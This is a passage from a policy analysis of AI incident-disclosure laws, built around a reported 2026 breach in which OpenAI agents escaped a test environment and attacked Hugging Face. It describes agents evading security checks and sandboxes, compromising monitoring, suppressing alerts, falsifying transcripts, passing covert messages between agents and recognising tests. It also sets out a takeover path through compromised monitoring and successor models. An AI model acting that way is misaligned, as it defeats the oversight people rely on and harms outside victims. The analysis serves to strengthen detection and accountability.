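The simplest fix is to move the thresholds. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes in its yearly review, it must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. But the legislature has to act on the advice, and Reason Foundation questions whether the department can persuade it to. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft of the California report, had already warned that better efficiency and distillation could make computing thresholds obsolete. California is still deciding which companies the law should cover, according to Singer and colleagues. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation,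 including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. A bill based on them could also revise the definitions.

A threshold based on spending would cover a laboratory that has billions from investors but nothing to sell. New York's original $100 million test worked this way, and the FRONTIER bill also takes spending on AI development into account. However, spending is harder for outsiders to check than the revenue of a listed company. A fixed sum also buys more computing power every year, so the test would gradually exempt more capable models. It would not cover a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards.

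Cloud providers and other hosts could report what developers don't. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 29 days. A cloud provider would notice a customer of that size, so a duty to report very large training runs could reveal developers unknown to the authorities. It could even reveal the distilled student, whose training would occupy 10,000 chips for about five weeks. Fine-tuning would be harder to spot. Training a model of the student's size on another 10 billion tokens takes about 4,200 chip-hours, which 64 chips can finish in under three days, and thousands of ordinary customers use that much computing.

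After release, a host that runs open models for paying customers can see some activity that the developer can't, such as one customer starting thousands of agents overnight, and it can switch them off. Reports from hosts would restore part of the missing incident reporting. They would also require hosts to watch their customers more closely, which is a real loss of privacy, and anyone with something to hide could move to private hardware or a foreign provider.

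Victims can also report incidents, sometimes before the developer knows it is responsible. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had caused it. A victim doesn't need to know who built the model, whether its weights are public or how many operations were used to train it, so victims' reports can cover every kind of developer that the thresholds miss. California, New York and Illinois already accept incident reports from the public, but their offices must review only the reports that developers send and "may" review the others. Requiring them to review reports from companies with evidence of a serious attack would improve the laws at little expense. In the electricity example, the utilities might be the first to see that something was wrong with the market, though they would probably not know that AI agents were the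 cause.

Recognising foreign rules could help with developers abroad. All three states can accept equivalent federal incident rules in place of their own, but not foreign ones. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. This would save paperwork for companies that already report in Europe, and it could make compliance more attractive to a foreign company that has to choose where to focus its effort. But it would bring in no new information unless regulators share what they receive, and it would not help with developers that report to no one.

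Of these remedies, reports from victims and duties on hosts seem most useful for open-weight models, because they don't depend on the developer knowing anything. Spending tests are better for secretive laboratories. None of them reaches a foreign government's project, and a state legislature can do very little about one.

Supporters of the present laws can reply that the laws already cover the companies most likely to build a dangerous system first. MultiState concludes that the original and final versions of New York's act both cover the most advanced developers. New dangers should appear first where the most computing power is, and an office that had to read reports from hundreds of small companies might miss an important one. The 2026 incidents that alarmed legislators support this reply, since they involved OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenues are far above the laws' threshold.

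The reply is persuasive for takeover and corrupted succession if the leading laboratory has customers. The invented figure of 90% for coverage in those scenarios seems reasonable today. It would have to fall if a laboratory without revenue took the lead, or if efficiency gains brought dangerous models below the legal threshold faster than legislatures could lower it. The reply is much weaker for multipolar failure. A leader can discover early what its own model does, but not how 200 companies' models will affect one another, because that harm doesn't exist until the others have caught up. The 60% assumed for that scenario may be a fair guess about the law's reach, but even if the law reached every developer, nobody would be responsible for reporting on how their models interact.

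## Whether misalignment gives signs that people can read

A law that covers the right developer is useful only if the developer has something to notice. Legibility, the third premise, combines three conditions. There must be a sign, meaning an event before the catastrophe that would be less likely if the AI were harmless. Someone must be able to observe the sign, and whoever observes it must interpret it correctly. Doctors face the same three problems: some diseases cause no early symptoms, some show up only on a scan that nobody orders, and some cause a rash that looks like an allergy.

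The invented figures for the premises put the chance of legibility at 50% in three scenarios and 60% in corrupted succession. Even 50% is fairly demanding, because three conditions that are each 80% likely give only about 51% together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). If people could correctly interpret only three signs in ten, legibility couldn't exceed 30%, however plentiful and visible the signs were.

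### Signs in the four scenarios

Whether a takeover would give any warning depends largely on the order in which AI systems become able to seize power, deceive people, and judge whether an attempt would succeed. If these abilities develop slowly and together, some system will probably try too early and fail, and a failed attempt would be hard to misread. If good judgement comes first, a misaligned system waits, and people see only good behaviour. Any sign would then be in the model's internal workings or written reasoning, which usually only the developer can inspect.

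Governments already publish many signs of gradual disempowerment, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. But a falling wage share has several possible causes, and in a growing economy it may not look like a danger. Suppose the share falls by half a percentage point a year while ordinary ups and downs move it by about one point. A statistician would need about six annual figures to be reasonably sure of the trend, and would still not know whether AI was the cause. A capable deceptive system is hard to detect because it may show nothing until late, whereas a gradual loss of influence is hard to detect because it is visible all along and people get used to it.

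*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on which events might rouse society to act, calls this second problem "frog boiling". *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares AI progress to a racing car. To a spectator, a car doing 150 miles an hour and one doing 400 both look like a flash, although an engineer would marvel at the faster one. Slow beginnings may also be a problem outside gradual disempowerment. *Q&A* (2026), an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that developers would probably lose control of a model "gradually, and then suddenly".

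Under multipolar failure, each observer may see only part of what is happening, as in the electricity example. The July attack posed a milder version of this problem, even though all the agents responsible came from one company. When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If agents from 30 developers had been active on the same servers, it would have been much harder to tell their actions apart.

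Corrupted succession happens inside one company, which holds all the records. The signs might include research results that keep favouring one design for the next model, or a successor that does suspiciously well on tests its predecessor wrote. But the company may rely on the suspect system to look for them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, describes how this could happen. Agents first establish a hidden operation inside an AI company and compromise its monitoring. They then bring in newer models, which hide the operation better. The July agents got some way towards compromising the monitoring by reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The 60% assumed for this scenario seems reasonable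 as long as people keep records that the models can't alter, but too high otherwise.

### What tests and written reasoning reveal

Developers look for misalignment mainly by testing models and by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Both methods have weakened as models have improved.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training models not to act covertly. The models misbehaved much less in tests afterwards. But their reasoning often showed that they recognised they were being tested, and they behaved better when they recognised it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models learning to spot tests rather than becoming more honest.

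A passed test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if misaligned models often recognise tests, as some invented numbers show. Suppose harmless models pass a test 95% of the time, as do misaligned models that recognise it, while misaligned models that don't recognise it pass 30% of the time. An official who thinks a model is equally likely to be harmless or misaligned then learns that it has passed. If misaligned models recognise 20% of tests, the official's estimate that the model is misaligned should fall from 50% to 31%. If they recognise 90%, the estimate should fall only to 48%, so passing is almost no evidence that the model is harmless. The developer's transparency report could truthfully describe both results in the same words.

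A model's written reasoning is valuable because it may reveal what the model hides in its answers. But in September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. This is a serious loss, because reasoning supplied much of the evidence about the July attack. When OpenAI later searched the records, it found that complex cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. These were very clear early signs, but OpenAI found them in retrospect, with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the attack. A developer without that knowledge might have seen less.

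According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Even investigators with good access can miss signs of misalignment. Cotra and her colleagues had far more evidence than the public or a state office would normally see, but they discovered the falsified transcripts only on the second-to-last day of their investigation. Cotra says it is hard to rule out better falsifications that they missed. An official who receives a "short and plain statement" of an incident would have very little chance of noticing anything similar.

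Experts also disagree about how to interpret what they find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, which it attributes to the pace of technological change. A company's alignment results have no accepted normal range like the one a doctor uses to read a blood test, so two competent people can draw different conclusions from the same results.

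### Why misbehaviour may become harder to see

One argument for passing disclosure laws quickly is that AI systems currently misbehave rather openly. They cheat on tasks, often explain in writing that they are cheating, and don't seem to care much about getting caught. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that METR and Redwood Research found the July agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had wanted to fool human investigators. If this openness won't last, reports developers file now will contain information that later reports may lack.

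The usual reply is that developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, so the rest remains. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a month, 80 times conspicuously and 20 times covertly. The developer's monitor catches 90% of the conspicuous cases and 10% of the covert ones, and training then reduces each kind in proportion to the share caught.

| | Conspicuous | Hidden | Total | Caught by the monitor |
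|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 26 | 9 |

The developer can truthfully report that detected misbehaviour has fallen by 88%. Total misbehaviour has also fallen, by 74%, so the training was worth doing. But hidden misbehaviour has barely changed and now makes up most of what remains, even though no model in the example has learned to hide anything. If training also teaches models to avoid getting caught, hidden misbehaviour could increase.

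Real training could turn out better than this, because a model might learn a general habit of honesty that reduces hidden misbehaviour as well as the conspicuous kind. A developer could check by keeping one good monitor out of training and seeing whether it also detects less misbehaviour.

The reply therefore makes disclosure less useful for measuring progress, but it strengthens the case for starting early. Officials shouldn't take a falling number of reports as proof of progress, especially if they don't know how the developer reduced the number. But if conspicuous misbehaviour is going to disappear, a government that waits five years to collect reports will miss the period when they were easiest to interpret. California's incident form has no question about whether the developer has since trained the model against the reported behaviour, and adding one would take very little effort.

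### The signs OpenAI saw before July 2026

The clearest evidence on whether people can read signs of misalignment comes from the two months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete without the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. The agent tried to get around the block and failed. Later that month other agents got through, and an internal team noticed some of the activity.

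On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to agents in the ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that the agents were using the software service as a message board and a way to move through the network. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation. After the crash a week later, responders found that agents had administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

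People at OpenAI observed signs of misalignment at least three times but misinterpreted them. Staff treated each event as a separate technical fault, and the leaders handling the outage eight days after 27 June did not know what the responders had learned about the message board that day. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company also concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If staff had seen the earlier events that way, they might have asked why the agents kept trying, as well as which security hole to close.

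Hindsight makes signs look clearer than they were, because anyone who works backwards from a disaster will find the alerts that mattered and overlook the false alarms. If 200 similar alerts had proved false, the staff on call on 27 June would have had reasonable grounds for letting the evaluation continue. But pausing one evaluation for a day or two disrupts a developer's work very little, so the staff didn't need to be sure of the danger before advising one.

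State officials take a harsher view. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that "multiple red flags" had preceded the intrusion. They cited a published account of an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Only the charge of missing signs implies that they were hard to read, since a company that ignores a sign has understood it well enough and carried on.

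No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint also gives a rough idea of how much outsiders can see. OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both counts are right, the public could read about only roughly a third of the incidents the company knew of, though these were not necessarily all successful attacks.

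Detecting warning signs faster has not solved the problem of interpreting them. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in.

### Whether a warning shot would change minds

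Many people in AI governance hope for a "warning shot", an event that shows the danger of AI clearly enough to change policy before a catastrophe. OpenAI called the July attack a warning shot. But Gwern, a writer on AI, objects that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition the catastrophe didn't happen, so anyone who already doubted the danger can call the event a minor bug that engineers will soon fix.

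The reaction to the July attack largely supports him. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, describes three interpretations that appeared within about a week. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which was the victim, found it "mind-blowing" that AI had carried out the attack autonomously. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, took it as evidence of the threat from superintelligence and renewed his call for an international ban. Security specialists such as Dan Guido mostly saw a badly built test environment with its safeguards turned off. Klonick sides with the specialists, arguing that OpenAI's description of unstoppable models also served as advertising and that Congress should "regulate the door" the company left open.

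Opinions still differ, even though OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings four weeks after Klonick wrote. In November the California Attorney General still dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and called the attack entirely foreseeable, although a prosecutor has an obvious reason to present it that way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers never intended. Cotra, who knows the evidence better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. One reader who commented on her post wondered why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the test machines from the internet.

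These readings conflict less than they seem to. A weak test environment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them kept attacking another company's servers. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which helps to explain why they persisted and also fits the Attorney General's charge of carelessness. People disagree mainly about what to fix. Those who blame only the test environment will ask for better sandboxes, which would do little to change a model that has learned to look for weaknesses to exploit.

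People can also agree entirely about an event and still reach different conclusions because they started from different beliefs. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. They said that if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, they would raise their estimate to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Someone who started at 10% and gave the same evidence the same weight would end at about 53%, while the sceptics would still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

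The sceptics said they would react even less to a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. It would raise their estimate only to 0.25%. This could be reasonable if they expected disasters on that scale to provoke such a strong public response that the remaining danger would be small.

Prior beliefs affect what people notice as well as how they weigh it. Before her investigation, Cotra, a specialist in AI risk, had seen press reports that OpenAI's agents were leaving notes for one another. The reports were accurate, and they described one of the most important signs. But nothing she knew of made the reports seem plausible, so she assumed that the reporters had probably garbled something routine, such as the summaries that agents write to keep track of long tasks.

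The public is likely to ignore the most useful signs of misalignment, because those signs appear before anyone gets hurt. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight requirements for a useful warning, including that it be sudden, unexpected, vivid, and clearly the work of AI. In one of its examples from cybersecurity, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but Americans remember it because it caused fuel shortages and panic buying. In another, hackers cut power in Ukraine, which was a more sophisticated attack but left little impression abroad. The July attack was sudden and, once OpenAI had admitted it, clearly the work of AI, but hardly anyone outside the industry felt its effects.

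More facts could settle some of these disputes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents actively deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. With those answers, a reader could tell a model with a lasting tendency to break out from one that happened to get out because nothing stopped it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and no state requires anything close to that in its incident form.

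The other remedy is to agree on an interpretation beforehand. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event persuades people who have already worked out what it would mean, and that earlier warnings failed partly because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. *Preparing for a warning shot* expects partial or ambiguous signals and urges people to plan how to read them. Large developers could put such plans in the frameworks they publish, which state law already requires to explain their thresholds for catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could commit to treating unauthorized communication between separate agents as a sign of misalignment and stopping the run. With such a rule, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to decide for themselves what the message board meant.

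## Whether developers look for problems and report them

The fourth premise is that developers look for signs of a problem and report what they find. Even a sign that anyone could read does no good if nobody looks for it or if the company that finds it keeps quiet. A disclosure law directly addresses only companies that keep quiet, and economic theory suggests that it may lead some of them to stop looking.

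### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that companies may reveal bad news without any law, because buyers read silence as a bad sign. Suppose every AI company knows its model's score on a safety test, from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. A company can keep its score private but can't lie about it. If nobody publishes, the public assumes that each model has the average score, about 50. Companies with scores above 50 then gain by publishing. Once they do, the public knows that the silent companies all scored below 50 and lowers its estimate for them to 25. Now companies that scored above 25 gain by publishing, and so on, until only the company with the worst score has no reason to publish. Economists call this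 unravelling.

Silence reveals a bad score only if the public knows that each company has a score. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, worked out what happens when the public doesn't know this. Suppose half the companies never ran the test, and outsiders can't tell which ones. A silent company may then have a bad score or no score. The untested models still average 50, which makes the silent group look good enough that companies scoring below about 41 keep quiet. The public treats every silent company as if it had scored 41, so one that scored 10 looks much safer than it is. If 90% of companies had run the test, only those that scored below about 24 would keep quiet.

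Frontier AI has been closer to the half-tested case. Before July 2026, hardly anyone outside the AI companies knew whether the companies searched their records for agents that had broken out of a test, so outsiders could infer little from their silence. OpenAI's disclosure made silence more suspicious, and Anthropic and Meta soon announced incidents of their own. This looks like unravelling, although Anthropic may have searched its logs because it was worried. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

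### Why companies might stop testing

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Steven Shavell studied how disclosure rules affect a seller's decision to gather information. A seller that may withhold unfavorable findings has more reason to investigate than one that must reveal whatever it finds.

Suppose a safety test costs a company 1. Good news is worth 4, perhaps because it attracts customers. Bad news costs 6 if the company must disclose it and nothing if the company may withhold it. Let p be the probability of bad news. The company's expected gain from testing is

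4(1 − p) − 1 = 3 − 4p if it may withhold bad news, and

4(1 − p) − 6p − 1 = 3 − 10p if it must disclose it.

A company that doesn't test gains and loses nothing, so it tests only when the result is above zero.

| Probability of bad news | Gain from testing if bad news may stay private | Gain from testing if the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −2 |
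| 75% | 0 | −4.5 |
| 90% | −0.6 | −6 |

When the chance that a model has a problem is below 30%, the company tests with or without a duty to disclose, and the duty makes it report bad results it would otherwise have hidden. Above 75%, it doesn't test in either case. Between 30% and 75%, it would have tested voluntarily but stops because of the duty. The duty therefore discourages testing of fairly risky models, where a test would be quite likely to find a problem.

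The example assumes that the company loses nothing by withholding bad news, because the public draws no conclusion from its silence. If unravelling worked perfectly, the company would also lose 6 by staying silent, and the duty to disclose would change nothing. The testing problem therefore arises where voluntary disclosure has failed, which is also where people most want a disclosure law.

Companies also have their own reasons to test. If finding a flaw early saves the company 3 by preventing an accident, the gain from testing under the duty becomes 3 − 7p, and the company tests whenever the chance of bad news is below about 43%. Shavell also found that sellers who can hide bad results may spend too much on information, so some of the lost testing would have been wasteful. This is less reassuring for AI, because an undiscovered flaw can hurt people who never bought the product, as it did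 at Hugging Face.

Some companies would break the law. Suppose the authorities catch a company that hides bad news 10% of the time, and getting caught costs it 8, the original 6 plus a fine of 2. Hiding bad news then costs 0.8 on average, while reporting it costs 6. A company willing to cheat would keep testing until the chance of bad news reached 62.5%, and would conceal any it found. Strict enforcement would deter this concealment but would also lead companies to run fewer tests.

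### The 80 incidents and the 27

In California's lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Rijo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the complaint contrasts the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office with the 27 it had publicly reported. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes all 80 as undisclosed, but that can't be right, because they include the attack on Hugging Face, which had been disclosed.

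It is hard to judge how serious the 50-plus unreported losses of control were. Rijo points out that the complaint describes only some of the 80 incidents as attacks on outsiders, although the state's press release calls them all "cyber incidents". OpenAI may also have grouped several events into one public report. Bonta's office apparently can't tell either, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

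OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit singles the company out. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The statement, as quoted, doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. In September, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. By that standard, OpenAI should disclose even minor incidents, unless the promise covers only new ones.

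Even the higher figure may be incomplete, because in October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The lawsuit may also discourage other companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI could admit to more than 80 incidents only because it had looked for them, and the number became one of the most damaging parts of the case against it. A company that had never searched its records would have had no number to give. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of monitoring its agents too little, so if he wins, companies will also risk being penalized for not looking.

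A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines. California's unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count violations quite differently.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

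The best evidence of OpenAI's openness is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the July attack. METR says three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published a 91-page analysis, while OpenAI's own report was 37 pages (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the analysis's conclusions, except where the analysis notes otherwise.

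The investigation's terms excluded much of what outsiders would need to judge whether OpenAI looks for problems and reports them. OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, so the agents' first escapes in May fell outside the main period. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could explain in detail how the agents tried to fool a test scorer, but not why OpenAI carried on after the signs it saw in May and June.

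A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticized OpenAI for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it for incidents above some level of severity. The criticism seems fair, but the limited investigation was still much better than none, because the investigators discovered the falsified transcripts. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to give them access.

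### Whether companies comply with SB 53

At the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law keeps the reports confidential and doesn't require anyone to audit them, so outsiders can't tell a company with nothing to report from one that is breaking the law.

Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with the framework it publishes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that risk level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had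 meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows that a company can benefit from loose wording in a framework it writes itself.

In November Bonta alleged more broadly that OpenAI had failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies include the published framework, that failure could violate SB 53. But he sued under older, more general laws, and the complaint has no separate claim under SB 53.

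The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average had fallen to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This edition added new criteria and companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable. The scores also predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and they measure openness rather than safety or careful testing. Still, if customers consistently penalized companies for disclosing little, the low scorers would have had a strong reason to publish more, and the gap between companies would be much smaller.

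The invented figures for the premises included a 70% chance, in every scenario, that a developer looks for the signs and reports them. That now seems too high. A company that finds 70% of its problems and reports 70% of those discloses only about half of the total, and OpenAI had published roughly a third of the losses of control it knew about. That share is an imperfect guide to what companies would do under a legal duty, because SB 53 probably didn't require most of those reports. But 50% seems a more reasonable guess, and it would lower the chance that a warning prevents a takeover from 5.1% to 3.6%. The chance that a developer finds and reports problems might be lower still under multipolar failure, where many developers would face less scrutiny than OpenAI does.

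### Making companies look

A duty to test would counter companies' incentive to avoid learning about problems. In the earlier example, a fine of 4.5 for failing to test would restore all the testing that the disclosure duty discouraged. A duty to test would also make a company's silence more informative, because the public would know that most companies had results.

Legislators would find it hard to specify which tests developers must run. A company that has to test but would rather not find anything can choose an easy test, and a misaligned model may recognise that a good test is a test. Legislators could more easily require developers to keep full records of what their agents do and search them regularly for a few specified events, such as access to another organisation's computers, messages between agents that should be isolated, or attempts to switch off monitoring. Anthropic's search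 of its test logs after the July attack suggests that large companies can do this. Such searches would miss anything agents had kept out of the records, but they would give a company much less control over what it finds.

Independent auditors could check whether a company looked for problems and whether it reported what it found. Mills reports that on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. However, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

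The expert panel that Governor Newsom convened in autumn 2026 proposed that California license auditors, so that it could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The panel also proposed that the state consider having officials assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own.

Good evidence supports assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them, although it comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had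 others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

A model's tendency to deceive is much harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions, and few organisations can yet measure it at all. An auditor could more reliably check simpler facts, such as whether monitoring was running, whether staff had searched the logs, and whether the number of incidents in the company's files matched the number reported. That last check would have exposed a gap like the one between 80 and 27.

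### Making companies report

Whistleblowers make concealment riskier. In the example, hiding bad news cost the company only 0.8 on average because the authorities caught it 10% of the time. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 75%, hiding would cost 6, as much as honest reporting. If the chance stayed at 10%, the fine would have to rise from 2 to 54 to have the same effect. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large AI company, so the risk of exposure probably deters concealment more than the fine does.

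SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than its supporters had hoped. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A security engineer who finds agents' messages while repairing a crashed service might not qualify, though that engineer could be among the first to see the problem. Newsom's panel would extend protection to contractors and former employees, which would help outside testers and people who resign over safety.

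More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, which shows that employees are willing to speak in general terms. But signing a public letter is much less risky than handing over a confidential incident log, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from speaking up about safety (NPR). Whistleblowers also can't reveal a result that nobody obtained. Stronger whistleblower protection would make bad news harder to hide, which could give a nervous company one more reason not to test. It would therefore work best alongside a duty to search the records.

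Immunity for prompt reporting reduces what a company loses by being honest, and aviation has long used such a scheme. Suppose the company loses 6 from bad news, 4 through fines and lawsuits and 2 through damage to its reputation. If it avoids the legal losses by reporting promptly, its expected gain from testing becomes 3 − 6p, where p is the probability of bad news. It then tests whenever p is below 50%, rather than only when p is below 30%.

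Immunity from SB 53's own fines would be worth very little, because those fines are small and most incidents so far have fallen outside the reporting duty. To change a company's behaviour, the immunity would have to extend to claims like those Bonta has brought. It could cover civil penalties while still allowing courts to order safer testing and victims such as Hugging Face to recover their losses. Companies would then still have some reason to avoid finding or reporting problems, but full immunity would leave people who had no say in careless testing to bear the losses from it. Legislators should also exclude reckless conduct, or a company could run a test it knew to be unsafe and escape penalties by reporting it afterwards.

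Immunity should also end once somebody else finds the incident. Companies would then have a reason to search their own records before outside researchers found the problem, and to report it within days. Newsom's panel recommends cutting California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and the 48-hour limit could also apply to immunity. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, companies would still benefit from investigating slowly, so immunity should also require them to have searched their records on schedule.

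## Whether anyone can act on what is disclosed

The fifth premise is that the disclosed information reaches someone who can act on it and does. This could fail even if a developer reports an alarming problem the same day it finds it.

To act on a disclosure, someone needs the expertise to judge the report, including noticing what the developer left out. They need the authority to demand records and question engineers instead of relying on a summary, and to order changes such as ending a training run or withdrawing a model. They must also be willing to use these powers against a rich company that many people depend on.

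A government can have some of these without the others. Britain has expertise, because its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

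The invented figures for the premises gave a 60% chance that someone acts on a warning of a takeover. If the response needs all four parts, each would have to be about 88% likely (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60).

### The offices that receive the reports

California sends its reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *Building Resilience* (2023), a background paper on wildfires, calls it the state's leadership hub during major emergencies. Developers file through a portal on the web page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The center also offers local governments free membership in a network that shares information about cyber threats. The staff closest to the reports therefore probably know more about hacking than about machine learning. Their knowledge would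 help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but much less with a model that hides its abilities.

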